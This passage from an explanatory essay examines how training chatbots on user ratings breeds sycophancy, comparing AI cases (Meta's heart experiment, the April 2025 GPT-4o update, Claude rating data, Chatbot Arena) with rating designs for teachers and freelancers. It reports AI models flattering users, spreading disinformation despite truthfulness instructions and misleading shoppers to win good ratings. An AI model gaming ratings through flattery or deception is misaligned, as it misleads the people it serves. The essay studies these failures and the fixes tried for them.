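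Competition for an audience can create a similar conflict. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models behaved this way despite instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so even the 188.6% rise could be small in absolute terms if disinformation was rare before training.

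### Hearts from real users

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the best evidence on real users. Han and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on the predicted chance that a user would give a response a heart, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from users of the Meta AI chatbot. All versions also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

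| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users rarely give hearts, so the 28% increase meant roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

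The cheerful tone and fond goodbyes are the clearest example of ingratiation in these experiments. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many questions as the original version did. Some of the missing questions were probably routine offers of more help, which users wouldn't miss. But when one user said they were having a bad day, the original version asked what was wrong, while a heart-trained version offered encouragement and a list of resources.

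The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it doesn't measure benefit directly. Training for hearts also replaced some of the training for helpfulness, so the score might have fallen somewhat even if the new goal had been harmless.

Safety scores fell by about the same amount in both heart-trained versions, even though hearts never had more than a quarter of the total weight. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' main experiments, by contrast, were trained on satisfaction alone. Han and colleagues found nothing as extreme as the results of the simulated experiments, which suggests that other rewards and milder pressure help. Harm to a small group of users is still possible, since averages over a million prompts could easily hide it.

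When Nie and colleagues trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings for Meta's character chatbots, the predictions relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply. Users also gave positive ratings much more often for some activities than for others, so a model could predict ratings well by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging the quality of the reply. A company that trains its chatbot directly on such predictions may reward it for replying to users who were already happy.

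### Warmth without ratings

Chatbots trained on heart ratings became warmer, but the training also changed other things. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated warmth by training without ratings in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The smallest model had 8 billion parameters.

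The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On ordinary prompts, their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

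A model trained only to sound kinder also became more willing to accept mistakes, so training a model to be ingratiating may also make it more lenient. But sycophancy can't explain all of the damage, because most of the gap was already there on ordinary prompts, where the user had stated no belief for the model to agree with.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Three models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone wasn't responsible. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that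 instructing two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

It may be possible to train models to be warm with fewer side effects. In ordinary conversation, people often sound warm while avoiding disagreement, so a model that learns to imitate warmth may also learn to avoid disagreement. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate the two by rewriting users' messages to be more disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. They were addressing the problem that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content, and their method reduced it across four models. The same approach might also reduce factual errors if the training examples showed an assistant kindly telling users they were wrong.

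## Ratings and sycophancy in deployed assistants

Companies usually change several things in an update, so it is harder to isolate the effect of ratings in a deployed assistant than in an experiment. The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT.

### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

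OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had been trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, more specific explanation, it said that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

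Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company suspected that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward scores correcting a student's flawed proof 1 point higher than praising it, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. With any one change, correction still scores 0.6 higher, but with all three, praise scores 0.2 higher.

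OpenAI knew what it had changed, that the new model was more sycophantic, and that its tests had missed this, but it was much less sure of the cause. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

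OpenAI could have measured the effect of the thumbs reward by training the same update without it and comparing the two models, but neither account reports such a comparison. According to the first account, OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the update probably gave them a larger or more direct role. The earlier version was more balanced, so thumbs data can evidently be used without producing sycophancy this severe.

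### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the model.

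The user trial was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should score well on them whether or not its advice has improved. The fixed question sets didn't depend on users' approval, but they weren't broad or deep enough to catch the problem.

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update doesn't necessarily conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people rated a more sycophantic chatbot lower. The drop in ratings was small, and the GPT-4o update also changed other things that users may have liked. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the preference in its trial.

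OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously, to consider an opt-in trial phase, and to announce even subtle updates. It said it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

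Complaints continued after the rollback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) is a study of 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 in ChatGPT's largest Reddit community. One user deliberately gave the model weak business ideas and found that it supported all of them. Other users, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, sought and valued affirmation.

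The researchers searched for words associated with sycophancy, so their collection can't show how common the problem was. Users' memories of particular versions may also be unreliable. One person recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account.

OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes as much less sycophantic. The article also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for engagement. If so, engagement as well as ratings could have pushed the model toward flattery.

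### What Claude's users approve of

OpenAI described its users' ratings without publishing them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published an analysis of a sample of 563,612 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in preference data.

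The researchers used Claude models to look for conversations with three kinds of "disempowerment potential". In the first, the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. In the second, the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong. In the third, the user hands over a personal decision or action, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred.

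Across the whole sample, 79.8% of ratings were positive. The table compares the approval of flagged conversations with that baseline.

| What the assistant might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

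The drop in approval after people acted on advice partly reflects how the researchers identified these cases, so it may not show that ratings correct themselves once users see the consequences. Signs of distorted actions and value judgements often included regret, such as a user saying they should have trusted their intuition, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Signs of distorted beliefs included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are still pleased.

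There may also have been few cases of distorted value judgements. The researchers found no signs of any in 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025. The finding about false beliefs is more useful for judging ratings because it shows that people can be misled, act on the false belief, and remain satisfied.

The higher approval for potentially harmful conversations is also hard to interpret, because each rating covered a whole conversation and the researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. But they found the same pattern across subject areas, so it's unlikely that flagged conversations scored well only because people rate personal chats more generously than, say, attempts to fix code.

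Only part of what the researchers measured is sycophancy. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs, but an assistant that writes a message for someone to send may be doing what they asked. The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". That is a loose standard, since a classifier that always output "mild" would fail to meet it only on severe cases.

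### Who leaves a rating

Claude's users can press a thumbs button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Anthropic thinks people are more likely to press it after an especially helpful or especially bad conversation, so the shared conversations probably include too many of both.

The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. This could be rating inflation, but Claude also improved during that year, and people may have had fewer basic failures to complain about. The mix of people and conversations may also have changed. Without a separate measure of satisfaction, like the private scores in the online labour market, the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

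The same problem affects the trend in conversations flagged for disempowerment potential, which became more common in the rated sample, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. If fewer people were rating failed coding attempts, personal conversations would make up more of the sample even if nothing about them had changed. But flagged conversations also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

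Severe cases are too rare to noticeably change an average approval rate. In the December sample, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. If the rate were the same among rated conversations, and every user in a severe case gave a thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. A model trained on individual conversations could still learn from the severe cases, just as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to treat a vulnerable 2% of users differently.

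### From users' thumbs to a reward model

Users' preference for risky conversations doesn't necessarily carry over to the reward model that a company trains. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a reward model similar in size to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit replies that disempower the user, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply with the highest reward-model score did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

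This reward model neither strongly favored nor discouraged such replies. The prompts were artificial, and the reward model scored single replies, whereas users had rated whole conversations, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that how a company uses preferences can matter as much as the preferences themselves.

The label "disempowering" also covers some replies that may be good. In one example, a parent asks what to do about a three-year-old having a tantrum because the television is off. Both replies advise keeping it off. One gives direct instructions and counts as disempowering, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best. The reward model scored the direct reply 1.25 and the other 0.56, and a parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer the direct reply.

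### Competing for votes

Developers also have a reason to seek high ratings on Chatbot Arena, where a high rank brings publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents that, until at least early 2025, some companies could test several versions of a model privately on the site and publish only the best score. It reports 10 private versions from Google between January and March 2025, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

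Publishing the best of several scores inflates a model's rating even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so some versions score too high by chance. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average.

The researchers showed the effect by entering the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. On the usual scale for such scores, a 38-point lead means winning only about 55% of votes, so a slight advantage in pleasing voters can move a model up many places.

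When versions really differ, choosing the winner also selects for whatever voters like, including flattery. Keeping the best-rated of N answers has a similar effect.

The version of a model that wins on the leaderboard may not be the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released for download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the site didn't guarantee that the two would match. Tuning for conversation isn't the same as tuning for agreement, but Meta did prepare a special version for the people who would rate it.

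Companies can also train on data from the site, and those with more models on it collect more of its prompts. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. A model could improve in this way without becoming more sycophantic, just by learning what visitors tend to ask.

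*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had felt disadvantaged there. But the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the leaderboard. The paper recommends that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

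### Adjusting votes for style and sentiment

Publishing every score would stop companies from hiding bad results, but voters could still favour charming answers. Chatbot Arena's organisers have partly addressed that problem with statistical controls. One adjusts for style, meaning an answer's length and formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Another adjusts for sentiment, or how positive the answer sounds.

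Both controls extend the Bradley–Terry formula. Without them, the log-odds that a voter prefers the first answer are just the difference between the two models' scores. With a control, they become

score difference + g × (difference in style or sentiment)

The votes determine g, which measures how much voters favour the feature when the models are otherwise equal. Suppose a model wins 57% of its votes against a rival, a lead of about 0.28. If its answers are always one step more cheerful than the rival's, and each step adds 0.2 to its lead, its adjusted lead is only 0.08. It would then win 52% of votes if both models' answers were equally cheerful.

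The controls adjust only for features that someone has measured. If an answer that endorses a user's mistake is no longer and no more cheerful than a correction, its advantage with voters would remain after the adjustment. The adjustment can also remove too much. When numbered steps make a proof easier to follow, for example, controlling for formatting discounts part of the help the assistant gave.

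A control on the public ranking doesn't change the votes. A developer that trains on raw votes will still teach its model whatever voters liked, including cheerfulness, unless it makes a similar correction in its own reward model.

### What developers say about their own training

Developers have confirmed that people's preferences still enter training, but they have disclosed little about the influence of users' ratings in particular. Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science blog that ordinary chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the training mix intended to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless. That data could have come from annotators, users or AI judges. Anthropic does mention feedback from users in its pages on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, as does Meta in its account of its character chatbots.

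None of these statements gives the weight of users' ratings relative to other rewards. In the GPT-4o update, that weight may have mattered more than the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data itself, since OpenAI believed the problem came from weakening its main reward signal. Two companies that both train on user feedback could therefore face very different risks.

In its summary of the disempowerment research, Anthropic said that sycophantic behaviour had declined across generations of its models but had not disappeared. The summary gave no figures for this, and the claim seems slightly at odds with the rise in flagged conversations among rated ones. They can both be true, because a model may flatter less in any given situation while people bring it more situations where flattery is likely. Anthropic also argued that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, since many users in these conversations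 had asked the assistant to make their decisions for them.

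## Rating designs tested on teachers and gig workers

Universities and online marketplaces have relied on ratings for much longer than AI companies, and some have tried to fix them. Most fixes change how people report their satisfaction, for instance by rewording the possible answers. This can make ratings more accurate measures of satisfaction, but they still reward pleasing people, because a client who enjoyed being flattered can accurately report that enjoyment. To remove the reward, an organisation has to judge the work by how much it helped or stop basing decisions on ratings.

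### Phrases instead of numbers

On many platforms, a five-star rating now means little more than that nothing went wrong. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether more specific answers would separate excellent work from adequate work. They ran a 90-day randomised trial in 2018 on the labour market where Filippas and colleagues had documented rating inflation. When clients closed a job, they filled in the usual feedback form, and 90% of them also saw an extra question, whose version was randomly assigned.

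| What the extra question asked for | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Average answer (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overall rating in numbers | 0 | 5 | 4.59 |
| A comparison with others the client had hired | Worst Freelancer I've Hired | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| An overall rating in words | Terrible | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| A comparison with the client's expectations | Much worse than I expected | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

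Clients gave five out of five in 80.6% of ratings on the numeric scale, but chose the top phrase in no more than 35.8% of answers on the verbal scales. Each verbal scale had three positive answers and two negative ones, so clients could praise an ordinary freelancer without calling them the best. They still rated more than 80% of freelancers "above average" or better.

To test whether the lower scores were also more accurate, Garg and Johari checked which answers predicted that a client would rehire the freelancer. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired them at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numeric five. Part of this difference arises because clients gave the top verbal rating to about a third of freelancers and a numeric five to four-fifths, so the verbal rating picked out a more select group. But the verbal scales were also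 more informative about the other freelancers. On the numeric scale, clients almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a five, whereas on the verbal scales the rehiring rate fell gradually from one answer to the next.

The verbal ratings didn't noticeably inflate during the 90 days. Clients who rated many freelancers became more generous, but only by roughly one point after 100 ratings. A bigger concern is that the new answers were private and didn't yet affect anyone's work. Once they do, freelancers can ask for the top phrase and clients can feel guilty about withholding it, much as private scores rose when the platform announced it would publish them. Garg and Johari told some clients that their answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score, which made almost no difference. Guilt may matter less with such phrases, or clients may already have guessed that the question was only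 a test.

### How many ratings it takes to tell two workers apart

Suppose a share p₁ of clients give one worker the top rating, and a share p₂ give it to another. With only a few ratings, the difference between the two workers could easily be due to chance. Researchers commonly want a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation. The expected difference reaches that size when each worker has n ratings, where

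n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the shares are 95% and 90%, each worker needs about 211 ratings. If another scale gives the same two workers shares of 60% and 40%, each needs about 46. Individual ratings are noisier on the second scale, but the gap between the workers is four times as wide, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. A freelancer with 20 clients a year would need more than ten years to collect 211 ratings and a little over two years to collect 46.

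These shares are only an illustration. A spread in ratings is useful only if it reflects quality, because ratings would also be spread out if clients picked phrases at random.

Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, showed that a platform can learn more from the same number of yes-or-no ratings by asking different clients different questions. For example, it might ask half of them whether the work was above average and the other half whether it was the best they had ever had. From any single question, Shan and colleagues construct an easier one and a harder one. On the easier question, each worker's chance of a "yes" is twice the original, up to a maximum of 100%. On the harder one, it is twice the original minus 100 percentage points, with a minimum of zero.

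| Worker | Original question | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Better | 60% | 100% | 20% |

On average, each worker gets as many yeses as before. But in this example, for each worker, one of the two questions always gets the same answer, so chance affects the total less. A calculation like the one above shows that telling these workers apart now takes about 16 ratings each, down from 46.

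Shan and colleagues prove that such a split never makes the ranking of workers less accurate. It improves the ranking unless the original question gets the same share of yeses for every worker or already divides workers perfectly into two groups. They also show that when every rating can use a different question, the best design spaces the questions' thresholds evenly, so that ten ratings sort workers into eleven equal groups. Two randomly chosen workers then end up in different groups, and therefore in the right order, about 91% of the time.

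A platform could do better still by choosing each question based on the earlier answers, the way someone guesses a number by repeatedly halving the range. Ten ratings could then separate workers into 1,024 groups, as long as the platform ranks them by the whole sequence of answers and not just by the number of yeses.

The figures for the best designs assume that every client can tell exactly whether a worker is above a threshold, which real clients can't. The splitting result allows for noisy answers, but a platform would still need two questions that clients answer in roughly the required way. Shan and colleagues offer a proof and simulations of the best scales, but no trial on a live platform.

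Verbal scales and paired questions both address rating inflation, but neither shows whether a client is pleased with the work or with the freelancer's compliments. Rehiring doesn't show this either, since people also go back to freelancers they like. A better scale might even reward flattery more. When nearly every acceptable job gets five stars, a freelancer gains little by charming a client who is already satisfied, but if the scale goes up to "Best Freelancer I've Hired", charm could turn a good rating into the top one.

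### Replacing stars with thumbs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collect less detail than stars. In 2025 Sora Jun and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of a home-services platform that had switched from stars to thumbs without warning its customers. They were studying racial bias, which is a separate problem from leniency, ingratiation and inflation, though inflation made the bias more harmful.

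According to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, a summary from Jun's university, the data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. Under the old system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. About 85% of customers gave five stars, so even a four-star rating from a fairly happy customer pulled a worker's average down. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the switch, white workers got a thumbs-up 95.9% of the time and non-white workers 95.4%, and the pay gap disappeared.

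The researchers think that a choice between two options makes customers consider only whether the worker did a good job, and their online experiments support this. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that people with racist attitudes also rated non-white workers more favourably on a five-star scale when told to focus on whether the performance was good or bad. The platform's switch wasn't a randomised trial, so something else could have changed at the same time, and the study covered only male workers.

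Thumbs ratings make small differences in quality hard to see, just as they do small prejudices. By the formula above, distinguishing a worker with 97% approval from one with 94% would take about 365 ratings of each. Jun and colleagues reply that five-star ratings were already too inflated to offer much detail. That seems fair for household repairs, where customers mostly want to avoid a bad worker. Garg and Johari similarly argue that asking ride-hailing passengers to compare each driver with the average would put drivers under needless pressure to stand out. The lost detail would probably matter more to someone choosing a programmer for a difficult project.

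Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings may also give workers less reason to charm customers who are already satisfied, because those customers can't give more than a thumbs-up. Workers can still get a thumbs-up by charming a customer whose job went badly.

### Revealing both reviews at once

Airbnb's hosts and guests review each other. If one review appears before the other person has written theirs, a guest might hold back criticism for fear that the host will criticise them in return, or retaliate for a bad review. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a randomised experiment from May and June 2014 that tested a way to prevent this. For some pairs of hosts and guests, Airbnb published each review immediately. For others, it hid reviews until both people had written one or the time limit had passed.

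Hiding the reviews made guests slightly more critical. The share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. But guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, which Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, attribute to less retaliation against hosts who had criticised them.

Nearly three-quarters of guests still gave five stars when hosts could no longer retaliate, so fear of retaliation can't explain most of Airbnb's high scores. Many of these guests may have enjoyed their stay, and others may have felt sorry for the host. The change also didn't noticeably help guests avoid poor listings, although Fradkin and colleagues had hoped more honest reviews would.

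Another Airbnb experiment shows why lower ratings aren't enough to prove that a design works. Many guests never leave a review, and they tend to have had a worse time than those who do. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a $25 coupon to review places that had no reviews yet. The coupon raised the review rate by more than half, and the additional reviews were more negative, but guests didn't end up better matched with places to stay. In an essay with the same title for Platform Papers, Fradkin explains that the extra reviews were less closely related to quality than the ones guests wrote unprompted.

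### Correcting ratings for generous grades

Universities can correct ratings for leniency more easily than marketplaces can correct them for charm, because they can ask students what grade they expect. Greenwald and Gillmore proposed using those answers to remove the advantage that lenient teachers get in student evaluations, and the University of Washington, where they worked, based a correction on their research. Students say on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they expect a lower or higher grade than in their other courses. Using data from more than 25,000 classes, the university estimated that each one-point increase in a class's average answer went with a rating about 0.34 points higher, after adjusting for class size and students' reasons for enrolling. The correction subtracts this estimated advantage.

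Suppose two teachers each have a rating of 4.40 out of 5. On average, the first teacher's students expect a grade of 4.5, and the second's expect 5.5. The university adds 0.11 to the first teacher's rating and subtracts 0.23 from the second's, giving them 4.51 and 4.17. It also adjusts for class size and the share of students who chose the course freely.

Adjusted and original ratings have a correlation of 0.89, so most teachers' standing changes only modestly. But when Greenwald and Gillmore applied a similar correction to 254 courses, about a tenth moved up or down by more than 30 percentile points.

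If 0.34 is the true effect of lenient grading, teachers can no longer gain, on average, by grading leniently. But the formula also takes the same 0.34 points from a teacher who explains the material so well that students learn more and expect grades one point higher. A university that overestimates the effect of leniency will therefore penalise good teaching, and one that underestimates it will still partly reward leniency.

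In *Making Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness Effective* (1997), published in the same journal issue, Marsh and Roche argued that lenient grading has relatively little effect on ratings. Their later article, *Effects of Grading Leniency and Low Workload on Students' Evaluations of Teaching* (2000), reported a correlation of only 0.20 between grades and overall ratings, and found that courses with more work got higher ratings. It also reanalysed the Washington data and concluded that differences in learning accounted for much of the link between grades and ratings.

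Greenwald and Gillmore replied that student questionnaires can't measure leniency directly, so the best evidence would come from experiments that change how strictly teachers grade. They also conceded that their correction might not be the best one. Wellesley's later limit on grades supports their view of the direction of the effect, but doesn't show that Washington's estimate of its size is right.

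In another study, *Grading leniency, grade discrepancy, and student ratings of instruction*, 754 undergraduates reported how lenient their teachers were. Teachers they considered lenient got higher ratings on 11 of 12 aspects of teaching. Asking about leniency measures it more directly than asking about expected grades, but students who like a teacher may also be more likely to describe the grading as lenient.

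The psychologist Wilbert McKeachie, who reviewed the original dispute, thought the main problem was that personnel committees used ratings without enough sophistication, not the ratings themselves or the correction (McKeachie, 1997, *Student Ratings*). The University of Washington acknowledges that other researchers disagree about leniency and that ratings adjusted with its formula won't be valid for every class.

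Other corrections don't account for lenient grading. IDEA's *Adjusted Scores in Student Ratings of Instruction* (2022) describes adjustments for class size, course difficulty, and students' motivation, preparation and work habits, all of which IDEA considers beyond the teacher's control. These adjustments make comparisons between teachers fairer, but teachers who grade generously keep any advantage in ratings that their grading brings.

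Even a perfect correction for grades wouldn't remove the effect of ingratiation, so the teachers whose students got cookies would keep their higher ratings. The University of Washington's evaluation forms also produce an index of how challenging students found a course and how much effort they put in. According to the university's *IASystem™ Interpreting Reports* (2015), this index correlates at only about 0.25 with the overall rating, so a dean who looks at both could notice a popular course that demands little. But the index still depends on students' opinions, and students can work hard without learning much.

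### Judging teachers by other evidence

A university that rewarded teachers for their students' marks in later courses would remove the reward for pleasing students, because a calculus teacher can't raise students' engineering marks the next year by giving them cookies or generous grades.

Individual teachers are hard to tell apart because they make only a small difference to later results. With the effect of 0.05 standard deviations found at the US Air Force Academy, distinguishing a teacher one standard deviation better than average from an average one, again at 1.96 standard errors, would take about 3,070 students each, or three decades of teaching 100 students a year. With the larger difference found at Bocconi, about 950 students each would be enough. Adjusting for students' earlier grades would reduce both numbers, but a university that doesn't assign students at random would also have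 to worry about better students choosing certain teachers.

Universities could more easily use students' later results to compare two teaching methods across many classes, or to check whether their ratings reward the right things. To judge one teacher, they would also need other evidence. They would have to avoid the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model too, because teachers judged only by later marks might neglect whatever the later exams don't cover.

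Peer review also removes the reward for lenient grading, because the teacher doesn't grade the colleague who observes the class. But a smooth lecture might impress a colleague as much as it impressed the students at Harvard, and teachers might imitate whatever style the observer prefers, like the workers in Prendergast's model of yes-men. A university could test whether colleagues judge better than students by comparing both groups' judgements with later results.

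A university can also keep student evaluations but stop using them in career decisions. In 2018 the arbitrator William Kaplan ruled that Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, could not use its student surveys to measure teaching effectiveness in promotion and tenure decisions. Kaplan accepted that students can report their experience of a course, but not that their average scores show how effective the teaching was. He favoured teaching dossiers and classroom observation by colleagues as evidence of effectiveness.

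The ruling removed one reward for pleasing students. Whether it also gave teachers more reason to help them depends on how well the dossiers and observations measure how much students benefit. The ruling is a legal decision about one university, so it isn't evidence that teachers grade more strictly once ratings stop counting.

Greenwald and Gillmore opposed giving up student ratings, partly because expert appraisals and standardised tests cost much more. They also compared a teacher's popularity to a doctor's bedside manner, which may not cure anyone but can make patients more willing to follow the treatment. Similarly, students who like a teacher may be more willing to do the assigned work or take another course. This is a good reason to collect ratings, but a weaker reason to base promotions on them. Teachers could still learn from ratings that only they see, as Remmers and Guthrie intended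 in the 1920s.

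## Rating designs tested in AI training

Like universities and marketplaces, AI developers can choose when to ask for ratings, whom to ask and what to ask about. Developers can also adjust the scores before they reach the model, or train on something other than ratings. Researchers have tested many of these options, but mostly on small models and seldom with ratings from real users.

### Waiting for the outcome

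In *Machine Bullshit*'s simulated shop, customers rated the chatbot before their purchases arrived, so it could earn good ratings by encouraging false hopes. A hindsight rating removes this opportunity because customers give it after they learn how the purchase turned out.

Waiting for real deliveries would make training very slow, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated them in a similar shop. A large language model played a customer who talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. The model then simulated what followed, such as finding out whether a television was really 8K, before judging which of two conversations had been better.

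The simulator may get some outcomes wrong, but the chatbot can't improve them by lying, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. For example, a false claim may persuade the customer to buy a television, but it doesn't change the television's resolution.

Liang and colleagues measured benefit separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,800 when a $1,400 product would have been enough scored 0.78.

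Training a small Llama model on the customer's immediate ratings of conversations raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but benefit fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but benefit rose to 0.18. Benefit was nearly as high, at 0.12, when the small model itself served as a crude simulator of the outcomes.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

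| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that compared them by ordinary satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that helped more, though choosing it would have barely lowered satisfaction.

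People tested the finished chatbots, but all the ratings used in training came from a language model. The shop is also an easy case, because the outcome is clear and comes soon. To simulate what happens to a student's proof, the simulator would have to predict how a teacher would mark it, and a developer with such a simulator could just reward the chatbot for judging proofs correctly. To simulate what happens after a quarrel, it would have to predict a friend's reaction from one side of the story. Some mistakes are also never discovered. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable product would not have received a lower rating for it.

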